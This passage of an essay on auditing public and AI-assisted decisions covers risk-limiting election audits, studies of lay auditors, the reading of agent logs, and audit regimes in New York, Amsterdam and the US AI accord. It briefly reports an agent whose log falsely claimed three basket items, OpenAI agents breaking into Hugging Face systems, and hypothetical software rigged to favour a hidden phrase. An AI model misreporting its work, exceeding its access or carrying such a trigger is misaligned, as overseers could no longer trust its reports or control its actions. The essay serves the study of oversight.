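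The sample size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a Senate race that the winner led by almost 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). Under Lindeman and Stark's formula, 40 matching ballots would confirm that result, although Texas follows its own procedure.

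The formula requires the machine's reading of each ballot. Without those readings, auditors can only look at whom the sampled ballots favour, and they need to sample far more ballots.

| Lead in a two-candidate race | Ballots needed with individual readings, if all match | Ballots expected without them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 24 | 120 |
| 10 points | 48 | 480 |
| 4 points | 120 | 3,860 |

Checking whole batches of ballots takes even more work. Auditors in Georgia did this in 2022 and had to tabulate more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that a method using individual cards would have needed about 1,300. Recording each decision separately likewise saves a city's auditors a lot of work.

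Some states check a fixed share of ballots. In Wyoming's 2026 election, election workers, small business owners and other locals hand-counted 5% of the ballots in certain races, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). A 5% sample is far more than necessary in a landslide and may be too little in a very close local race. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that the initial sample size matters less than a sound rule for when to stop counting and when to count more.

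### What an observer can check

An observer needs no preparation to watch the dice, follow a worker to the right box, count to the 24th ballot and see whether the mark matches the machine's reading. They need a calculator to divide 4.8 by the margin, and a computer and a program from a source they trust to check that the seed produced the right list of ballots.

Watching the checkers work is useful because they make mistakes too. One Wyoming county found ten discrepancies and attributed all of them to the people counting. In Colorado, which has held these audits since 2017, the most common cause of discrepancies is that the audit board fetched the wrong ballot, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) FAQs*. The state has never traced a discrepancy to a malfunction of the voting system.

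Most observers have to accept the rest on authority. They can't derive the 4.8, judge whether the program's numbers are random enough, or prove that 96 ballots can represent 10,000. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* helps with the last point by having people draw from two decks of playing cards, where each card raises or lowers their confidence in a reported result. The exercise makes the idea plausible but doesn't prove the formula.

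In Texas, some people rejected the idea outright. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that the activist Joe Oltmann, who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a hand count of the whole race. He is wrong about the dice, which keep officials from choosing convenient ballots. But people can follow a full hand count without trusting a statistician, so the German court's standard for elections would favour it.

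### Using the method on refusals

The housing office can copy the public dice rolls and the comparison with an independent record, but it also needs a stopping rule, which says when to stop checking files. Suppose volunteers want to show that fewer than 5% of refusals are wrong, and they find one fault in their 59 files. They might decide to continue to 93 files, which would have been the right number if they had planned from the start to allow one fault. But a system with a 5% fault rate now has two chances to pass, so its chance of passing rises from about 5% to about 7.5%. Unlike the simple formula that gives 59 files, Lindeman and Stark's formula allows for repeated looks at the evidence. A statistician should set the stopping rule before the audit starts, and volunteers can then follow it.

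A more basic difference is that a few misread ballots rarely change the outcome of an election, while every wrongly refused household loses its grant. A sample showing that at most 5% of decisions are faulty could still leave 20 such households undiscovered among 412. At three minutes a file, volunteers could check all 412 in about 20 hours, so a full check would be better here than a sample. Sampling makes sense for tens of thousands of decisions, or as a quick test of whether a full check is needed.

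### Decisions without a paper ballot

The method requires a record that comes from outside the system, that the person concerned could check, and that everyone reads the same way. Lindeman and Stark assume that each ballot has a correct interpretation under rules fixed before the audit starts. Only some AI-assisted decisions meet these conditions.

| Task | Nearest thing to a paper ballot | What it can settle |
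|---|---|---|
| Reading the amount on a payslip | The applicant's own payslip | Whether this reading was right |
| Reporting what a witness said | The recording | Whether the report matches the words |
| Predicting which applications contain errors | The result of an investigation | How often such predictions come true |
| Judging hardship from a letter | None | Whether similar letters get similar treatment |

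When software copies or looks up a fact, or adds up figures, people can usually check the result against the original document or recording. Two people checking the same result will mostly agree on whether it is right, though faint print and mumbled words cause some disputes, as unclear marks on ballots do.

When software makes a prediction, no document can yet show whether it is right, because the outcome comes later. Even then, one outcome can't refute a probability. If a score puts the risk of an error at 30% and the application turns out to have no errors, the score may still have been right. An auditor has to collect many applications with that score and see whether about 30% contain errors. Often the decision prevents the outcome from being known. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. The city can fill this gap by investigating some households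 at random, whatever their score, but that means intruding on people whom nobody suspects.

Judgements of merit are harder still to check, because there may be no later fact to compare them with. Young and Matthews point out that pain has no objective marker, so a doctor has to interpret what the patient reports and does. Deciding how much hardship a letter describes, or which of two job candidates is more promising, also requires interpretation. The city could ask three officials to rank the same letters without seeing the model's advice. If they agree with one another but not with the model, the city has a reason to distrust the model. If they disagree among themselves, their rankings can't show that the model is wrong.

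Paired tests still work in these cases because they don't require a correct answer. If a letter gets more priority under a different name, a person can object to that without knowing how much priority the letter deserves.

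## What people without training have found when they audited AI

In principle, anyone with three payslips and a calculator can find the mistake in the June household's refusal. To see how well people find faults in practice, researchers have asked online volunteers, students, teenagers and teachers to look for them in AI systems. The results are encouraging for some kinds of fault.

### Judging a system from its description

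*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying the work of a public office. The researchers recruited 110 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each of them up to three of 13 short descriptions of systems that a government might use. One described an algorithm that a city housing authority uses to rank applicants for public housing. Participants said what each system might overlook and how bad a mistake would be, and chose from a list the groups it might harm.

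The participants had little preparation. They watched a short video on bias in AI and answered two questions about it, and anyone who got either question wrong was excluded from the study. The rest had therefore shown that they could follow a lesson on bias. They also saw a worked example in which Eric, an invented social worker, audits a hiring system. Jackson and colleagues accept that this example may have steered participants towards social inequality.

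The researchers had made their own list of the groups each system put at risk. Of the participants, 81.5% named at least one listed group, but on average they found only 51.6% of the listed groups. Everyone named an expected group for the systems that allocate housing and distribute Covid vaccines, but only 29.6% did so for a system that evaluates educational content. Participants rarely overlooked race or national origin. When the researchers expected them to pick gender, they did so only half the time, compared with 43% for age and 29% for parents.

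Naming one correct group is an easy test, since someone who ticked every box would have passed. The researchers' list of correct groups is also open to dispute. Some participants worried about veterans or sexual minorities, whom the researchers hadn't expected any of the 13 systems to harm. The researchers counted those answers as false positives, but a few may have been valid concerns.

Participants also rated the risk of a mistake from 1 to 5. Their ratings suggest some ability to judge severity, but not much. They rose by only 0.14 points for each step on the researchers' own five-point severity scale, so a system at the top of that scale would score about half a point more than one at the bottom.

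Their views on fairness were less settled than the paper suggests. While 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, 49.5% agreed that an algorithm should pursue only its main goals without considering those needs, so at least about four in ten must have agreed with both. A council would need to ask more carefully to find out which principles its residents support.

The participants in this study predicted what might go wrong without using a live system or seeing the record of a decision, and nobody checked whether their predictions were right. These predictions can still help an auditor decide which groups to compare. If the housing office's auditors had asked a few dozen residents, somebody might well have mentioned people who move often.

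### Faults that users noticed first

The best-known discovery by an ordinary user concerned the software Twitter used to crop pictures automatically into previews. The user noticed that when a picture showed one light-skinned and one dark-skinned person, the preview left out the dark-skinned one. He posted his suspicion that the software was racially biased, and other users repeated the test (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2025, *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps*). In 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for further biases in the software.

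*Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, by Shen and colleagues (2021), analyses several such cases and argues that users can find harmful behaviour that formal audits miss, whether or not they know how the algorithm works. The cases show that this can happen, but not how often users' suspicions are right, because nobody records the suspicions that prove unfounded.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, tried to turn ordinary users' hunches into a systematic check. They built a program, IndieLabel, and applied it to Perspective API, a widely used filter that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how an audit works. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. The software uses these ratings, along with earlier ratings from other people, to predict how the auditor would rate thousands more. It then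 shows, topic by topic, where the filter's scores differ from the auditor's predicted ratings. The audit takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. The filter let through veiled hate and flagged slurs that the communities concerned have reclaimed. Most of the ratings were predictions, so an auditor has to read the actual comments before complaining, which the program makes easy.

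The auditors sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. More data about the filter wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it was about which rule the filter should follow.

### Comparing pictures

Image generators suit untrained auditors because anyone can see the output. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 45 university students a ten-minute introduction and then 40 minutes to look for harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. The researchers' website can show the results of two descriptions side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to much better-quality pictures of "Indian people". Of the students' 164 reports, 74% compared the results of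 different descriptions.

In a preliminary study with 11 adults aged 18 to 80, most participants did not naturally draw on their own experience. The website therefore gave students worked examples and instructions to think of descriptions that might produce harm to themselves or to people they care about. Students who opened more examples reported more problems for each description they tried, but many of their reports were close variations on the examples.

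Most students focused on the same topics. Of the 205 labels they attached for affected groups, 69% were race or gender, which experts have studied for years. The website pointed out neglected topics, and some students then examined them, but those topics still received much less attention than race and gender.

Another 84 people, recruited online, read the reports. On average, 80% of them could understand why the student considered the pictures harmful, though this measures how clear the reports were more than whether they were true. Most of these readers could not understand a few reports that the whole research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that the students who wrote them belonged to minorities with few members among the readers. If so, accepting or rejecting reports by majority vote would discard some of the observations that experts are least likely to make.

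Ten people who evaluate AI products for a living, mostly at large American companies, found the reports useful. But the reports don't show how often the image generator produces a bad picture. Its output is partly random, so two small sets of pictures may differ by chance. Until someone repeats the comparison many times, such a report is only a lead for an auditor to investigate.

### Teenagers and teachers

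In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers to get an image generator, an image search and a search bar to produce something wrong, objectionable or harmful. The teenagers often tested the tools on subjects they knew well. A girl who crochets saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another noticed that a picture showed the wrong species of shark.

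The researchers agreed with all 32 entries in which a teenager reported a fault. This was partly because the task was so broad, and it doesn't show how many faults the teenagers missed. Fifteen of the 17 teenagers had some computing experience, although for a few that meant little more than having used a chatbot.

Halfway through, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on bias. The share of their tests that concerned race, gender, occupation or another aspect of identity rose from 11.4% before the lesson to 48.4% after it, while the share that checked a plain fact fell from 16.7% to 4.7%. The study had no comparison group, but the lesson seems to have redirected the teenagers' attention more than it widened it. Anyone who briefs volunteers for an audit should expect them to find the kind of fault that the briefing describes.

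Morales-Navarro and colleagues wanted teenagers to audit more methodically. In earlier workshops, participants had tested about five pictures each and sometimes drew hasty conclusions. The researchers then divided an audit into five steps: forming a hypothesis, choosing the inputs, running the tests, analysing the results and reporting them. The new workshop required at least 30 pictures and provided tables for recording inputs and outputs. The five steps took seven and a half hours.

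In the second week, 14 teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the AI model behind a TikTok tool for making picture filters. The researchers, who had experience of such audits, also analysed it. According to a summary of the work, the two groups' counts of how often the model changed a person's apparent race, gender or age differed slightly, but their conclusions were similar. The teenagers also thought to look for age bias, which professional audits seldom cover. This audit is the best evidence in these studies that beginners can measure a pattern and not just notice one, though the teenagers had close guidance from people who knew how to audit.

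State schools in Hawaii must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there already use chatbots to plan lessons. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, invited 22 of these teachers to four one-hour workshops to design tools for auditing AI. The teachers did not carry out an audit, but they commented on sample outputs and described others they had come across.

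One sample was a maths puzzle about children picking pineapples, which a chatbot had written for ten-year-olds in Honolulu. Teachers found the local reference shallow, though an outsider might have thought it a nice touch. They pointed out that pineapples are associated with the colonisation of the islands, and would have preferred taro, which their pupils know from their own lives. Another teacher had caught ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Maui, of the kind that the state's standards require pupils to learn. Teachers also complained that chatbots present Hawaiian history from the American government's point of view and the culture as a thing of the past.

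The puzzle also has an arithmetic fault. Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28, which means Kai picked 4.8 pineapples. A person who catches one fault may miss the other, because the first takes knowledge of the plantations' history and the second takes doing the sum.

### When AI agents help the auditor

Many untrained auditors struggle to think of something to test. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with AI agents that suggest tests. In February 2026, 71 students on one university course looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as unsafe recommendations or invented product details. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with the agents, which also pointed out possible failures and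 drafted a report. About half worked alone first.

With the agents' help, the students' average share of successful tests rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better than on their own, six did worse, and 35 found nothing with or without help. Individual students also tried a wider range of approaches with the agents, but the group as a whole had already covered that range without them.

It is hard to tell how much of the increase is real, because the students decided whether their own tests had succeeded. Even the tests that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the agents were available, 12.9% of the time compared with 4.4%. The students may have learned from the agents' suggestions. They may also have counted things as failures that they would have accepted if an agent hadn't flagged them. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing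 which ones involved agents.

The results suggest that the agents influenced the students' verdicts. The agent that looked for failures reported one in 275 of 310 exchanges (89%), and the students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of these. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 tests as successful. So in more than 200 cases they seem to have recorded a failure type for a test they didn't consider successful, perhaps because they left the agent's label unchanged. They also rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone.

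Of the 160 reports drafted for them, students submitted 150 without changing a word. These reports were about three times as long as the ones students wrote themselves, so a reader could easily take them for more careful work. One student admitted hardly thinking about them.

An audit is supposed to be an independent check. If the tenants' association has an agent read the refusals and its volunteers approve whatever the agent flags, the volunteers aren't providing one. They could write down their own verdict on each file before seeing the agent's, which would take longer but would show where the two differ. The agents in this study ran on Gemini 2.5, a model from 2025. Newer agents will probably find more faults and make fewer mistakes, and people may check them even less.

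### Knowing the setting and seeing inside

Supporters of lay auditing argue that because ordinary people know the setting, they notice harms that experts miss. The reclaimed slurs and the pineapples are good examples. An engineer can't test for an offence he has never heard of, and he wouldn't learn of it even with full access to the software.

The evidence that people without training find problems experts miss is thinner than the number of studies suggests. To show this, researchers should give both groups the same system and the same amount of time. Only the TikTok study came close, and there the two groups mostly agreed. Lam and colleagues instead compared their participants' findings with earlier published audits by experts. When students could choose any topic, most chose race and gender, as experts do.

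Others argue that outside access is not enough, because someone who can only use a system or read its output can miss faults that are plain to a specialist who can see how it works.

Rare faults are the simplest example of what outside testers can miss. Suppose the city's payslip reader always misreads payslips from one payroll program, and one payslip in 2,000 comes from that program. An outsider who tests 1,000 random payslips has a 61% chance of never encountering the fault. A specialist with the supplier's list of tested formats could see at once that this program's format is missing. A deliberate fault would be even harder to find from outside. If someone had rigged the software to favour letters containing a certain phrase, it would look normal to everyone who didn't use that phrase.

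Outsiders also have trouble finding the cause of a fault. Park and colleagues showed their students' findings to four people who evaluate AI systems professionally. One of them immediately wanted to know whether the failures came from the model itself or from a missing filter around it. The customer sees the same bad answer either way, but what the company has to repair depends on the cause.

Some influences leave no visible sign in a single answer. In the experiment with the river and the salt flat, researchers found indications inside the model that it was leaning towards an answer before it had written any reasoning. A user could suspect this only after asking many paired questions, and would still have to guess at the mechanism.

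There are strong reasons for somebody to have inside access, but they don't make what people find from outside less trustworthy. A wrong refusal is wrong even if nobody can explain it, and ProPublica's journalists found a pattern in the COMPAS scores without seeing the formula. Inside access doesn't guarantee success. Anthropic's staff had all their own transcripts and still missed one of four serious incidents in their first search.

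Training and access do not always go together, though the dispute also treats them as if they did. Well-trained journalists and researchers have audited systems entirely from outside, and a person with no training can look inside by obtaining their own file. The June household would find the city's mistake as soon as it saw the figure of 2,710 euros, while a statistician without the file would not. Access matters more than training for decisions like this one, but an auditor needs both to find a fault in the model's internal workings.

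### Which audit questions the evidence covers

The studies cover the four questions that an audit can ask very unevenly.

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues: 13 described systems | Are the principles acceptable? | Nobody tested a system |
| IndieLabel: toxicity filter | Is the system acceptable over many cases? Are the principles acceptable? | Most of the auditor's ratings are forecasts |
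| WeAudit and Solyst and colleagues: pictures and searches | Is the system acceptable over many cases? | Single examples, no rates |
| The TikTok audit | Is the system acceptable over many cases? | Close guidance from researchers |
| Zhao and colleagues: teachers in Hawaii | Are the principles acceptable? | Researchers chose the samples |
| Park and colleagues: shopping assistant | Is the system acceptable over many cases? | Students judged their own success |

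None of this work shows whether untrained people can tell if a particular decision followed its rules or if its record is accurate, which are the questions that matter most to someone whose application was rejected.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

A search found no experiments in which lay people read real decision traces. In the closest studies, people checked the records that AI agents keep of their own work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies, with 12 participants each. The agent did tasks in a web browser and recorded its plan, actions and screenshots. Participants in the first two studies worked for a large technology company and were somewhat familiar with AI agents, so they should have found the checking easier than most people would.

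They still missed many errors. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant who was ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket, and believed it. The basket contained two. Like the 2,710 euros, the log entry had been false from the start, and the participant could have checked it against an independent record, the basket shown in the browser.

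In the second study, participants used different summaries of the agent's work to judge whether its finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flow chart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the conditions the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between the two formats, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure looked reasonable.

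That is a warning for designers of decision traces. The procedure in the June case also looks reasonable, so a reader who only follows the steps will probably approve the refusal. A checkable statement is more like the list of conditions, because it shows the reader what to compare with what.

For the third study, the researchers built a display around such a list. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Analysts who worked with explanations of a model's output showed the same false confidence.

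Other studies tested people with relevant experience. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people who had used coding agents located errors better in a visual display than in the ordinary log. People may overestimate how much they check. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that 69% of its 16 participants double-check an AI's calculations by hand, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. Most tools for reading these records are for developers. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes one for ordinary users, the first as far as its authors know.

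### What an experiment with decision traces would measure

A proper experiment would use closed cases from a real office, with the names removed. Some would be decisions that an appeal had shown to be wrong, so the researchers would know the fault. Experienced caseworkers would have rechecked the others and found them correct. One group of readers would get no preparation and another would get an afternoon's briefing. A third group, caseworkers from another office, would show the best performance to expect.

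Each reader would mark a decision as right, wrong or impossible to judge from the record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered a similar third option, and realised during the study that it was sometimes the correct answer. "Impossible to judge" would be correct for a trace without the payslip images, or for a risk score that nobody can assess from a single file. A reader who confidently approves such a case has made a mistake, even if the decision turns out to be right.

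The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as the errors that readers catch, because someone who rejects every decision will catch every error. Suppose volunteers spot 80% of wrong refusals but also object to 10% of correct ones. If 20 of the city's 412 refusals are wrong, the volunteers will raise about 55 objections, only 16 of them justified. That could still be useful, because an official can recheck 55 files much faster than 412. But four households would remain wrongly refused, and officials might start ignoring objections after the first dozen mistaken ones.

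The test could also record whether readers can point to the faulty entry, how long they take and how sure they are. Half could work from the technical file and half from a plain-language version with the payslips attached. If the second group did much better, the city would know that its records were harder to read than necessary. If both groups did badly, more disclosure alone would not help.

Twelve people per study would be too few. If every reader saw one faulty file, the researchers would need about 80 readers in each group to distinguish reliably between a group that catches 60% of errors and one that catches 80%. At least some of the readers should have applied for a housing grant themselves, because the case for lay auditors relies on what they know about the setting, and people recruited at random on a website may know very little about these grants.

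## Dividing the work between citizens, experts and software

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best way to decide who should do each step is by the work it involves. The table gives the least preparation that seems sufficient for each step. The last column applies only where an expert or a program does the work.

| Step | Preparation | Reason | What a citizen takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
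| Judge whether the principles are acceptable | None | This is a political question | – |
| Turn a precise rule into a checkable statement | Short briefing | The auditor has to know which details to ask about, such as gross or net pay | – |
| Obtain one's own file | None | A letter is enough | – |
| Compare the record with the documents and redo the sum | None | It takes three payslips and a calculator | – |
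| Match posted letters to log entries | Short briefing | Volunteers need a rule for duplicates and late letters | – |
| Check that nobody has altered the log | None to run a program, professional skill to write one | Hardly anybody can calculate the hashes by hand | That the program works, and that matching hashes mean an unaltered log |
| Draw a random sample and check the files | Short briefing | Dice and a numbered list are enough | – |
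| Set the sample size and stopping rule | Professional skill | A plausible rule can let a bad system pass too often | That the sample supports the conclusion |
| Explain differences between groups | Professional skill | Different causes can produce the same percentages | That the statistician considered other explanations |
| Change one detail of a case and run it again | Short briefing to write the cases, professional skill to analyse them | Outputs also vary by chance | That the test copy matches the system in use |
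| Find out why a model produced an output | Professional skill | It takes access to the model's internals | That the method found the real cause |
| Sue for the records | Professional skill | Courts have their own procedures | The lawyer's judgement |

An applicant can do almost all the important checks on a single refusal made under a written rule. Experts are needed to examine patterns across many decisions and to assess outputs that nobody can recompute.

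Even experts can only use what the operator lets them see. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter cases and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the numbers inside the model. Outside-the-box access can include code, data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

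Software can take over some of the expert's work. A current language model can calculate how many files to sample, or explain why movers might have a low error rate even if the fraud score is accurate. A volunteer who can't judge the answer can at least ask another company's model the same question. But neither model can obtain records the city is withholding.

Experts rely on software too. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.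 Someone who trusts an expert's report may therefore be relying on software that the expert doesn't trust, so the report should state where software did the analysis.

### New York: the employer commissions the audit

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves the checking to experts. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use certain automated tools to select or score job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer or the tool's supplier commissions the audit, and the employer must publish a summary on its website.

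The test compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, though this is only a rule of thumb. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

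The city keeps no central list of audits, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for them. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. But according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

Outsiders can't tell whether the companies without an audit have broken the law or are exempt, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study of the law, is named after this problem. Renewals are easier to check. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

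In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Such gaps can change the ratios a lot. Suppose 50 more people in the example had applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's ratio would fall to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

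The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's notice, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its reviews of companies inaccurate. According to a compliance blog, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches in a review of 32 companies, where the department had found one.

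Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would gain from stricter enforcement.

### Amsterdam: residents advise and the city tests

Amsterdam asked residents for advice while developing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model was trained on past cases and used 15 data points. People whose applications were flagged could be asked for bank statements, interviewed or visited at home.

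At the end of 2021, the developers presented the model to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on work and income. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a website about research in the city, they explained the data, the bias analysis and the effects on staff in depth, then took questions.

In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It thought that treating a person's age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that catching a small percentage of irregular applications did not justify processing so much personal data. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. The developers removed variables that might lead to discrimination but continued the project.

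The city then ran technical tests to measure what the residents could only suspect. It used the model on recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. None of the model's 15 data points stated a person's nationality or ethnic background, so reading the list would not have been enough to reveal these disparities.

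The city gave past cases different weights and retrained the model, and most of the difference disappeared. But when it used the new model on real applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

These results depend on the measure used. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among flagged applicants, the flag was wrong for 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The city decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

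The city and Lighthouse Reports reached conflicting conclusions about the pilot. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

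In November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. The alderman responsible stopped it that month because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024.

### Platforms and AI developers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. The auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the act, including assessing and reducing risks from its algorithms. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies must give auditors access to their algorithms and test environments.

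The companies choose and pay these auditors. Under the act, a company whose audit is not fully positive has one month to explain how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or justify not following them. It must then publish the audit report and its reply, though it may remove confidential information.

Six American companies have promised outside audits of their AI models, though they have no legal duty to do so. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed an accord with President Trump. Each agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, but that there is no deadline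 for the auditors to finish.

The accord lets companies choose their own auditors and doesn't settle who pays, although a company that hires an auditor normally does. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on independence and no duty to publish the results. How much the public learns will therefore depend on what each company agrees with its auditor.

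Anthropic and OpenAI had already named outside evaluators. At Anthropic, six researchers from the non-profit METR received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can make METR remove a few predefined categories of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

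OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the task, and that public reports will follow. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but considers the terms weaker than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

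### When relying on an expert leaves citizens in control

Suppose a statistician reports that the invented city's fraud score treats recent movers fairly. The tenants' association can't redo the analysis. In an election, the German constitutional court would not accept such a report in place of citizens' own checks, but for a complex score there may be nothing better. The association still has some control if it can find out that the report is wrong and make the city act if the report is critical. For that, it needs:

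- a published standard and method, so that the statistician can't pick a meaning of "fairly" that the score happens to meet
- evidence that others can re-examine, so that a second expert can find mistakes
- an auditor whom the city did not choose, because one who wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle
- a right to put questions, because tenants may know of a problem that the statistician never considered
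- a duty on the city to answer the findings, because otherwise it can ignore them

New York has a published standard, and it lets even untrained readers catch some errors. Auditors must compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. The standard's weakness is that no result counts as a failure. In Amsterdam, the project could go ahead only if discrimination was prevented, and it ended when the city couldn't be sure of meeting that condition. The American companies are due to hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards for internal controls have to be in place, so some auditors may start without a fixed standard to apply.

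Amsterdam came closest to letting others re-examine the evidence. It gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documentation. Data protection law prevented it from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back the totals. The journalists acknowledge that the city could have invented the figures, although they saw no sign of this. The city also couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. In New York, employers only have to publish a summary, and some replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. METR's readers will have to trust its account of confidential material, but they will at least hear if METR objects to a removal.

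Audited organisations chose their own auditors in New York, on the EU's platforms and under the American accord. Such auditors can still do honest work, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists safeguards, including that evaluators should hold no shares in the company. But an outsider may find much more. The Comptroller, who did not depend on the city department for the job, found 17 potential breaches, while the department, which was in effect checking its own work, found one. A city could let the tenants' association choose from a list of qualified statisticians, with the city paying the fee.

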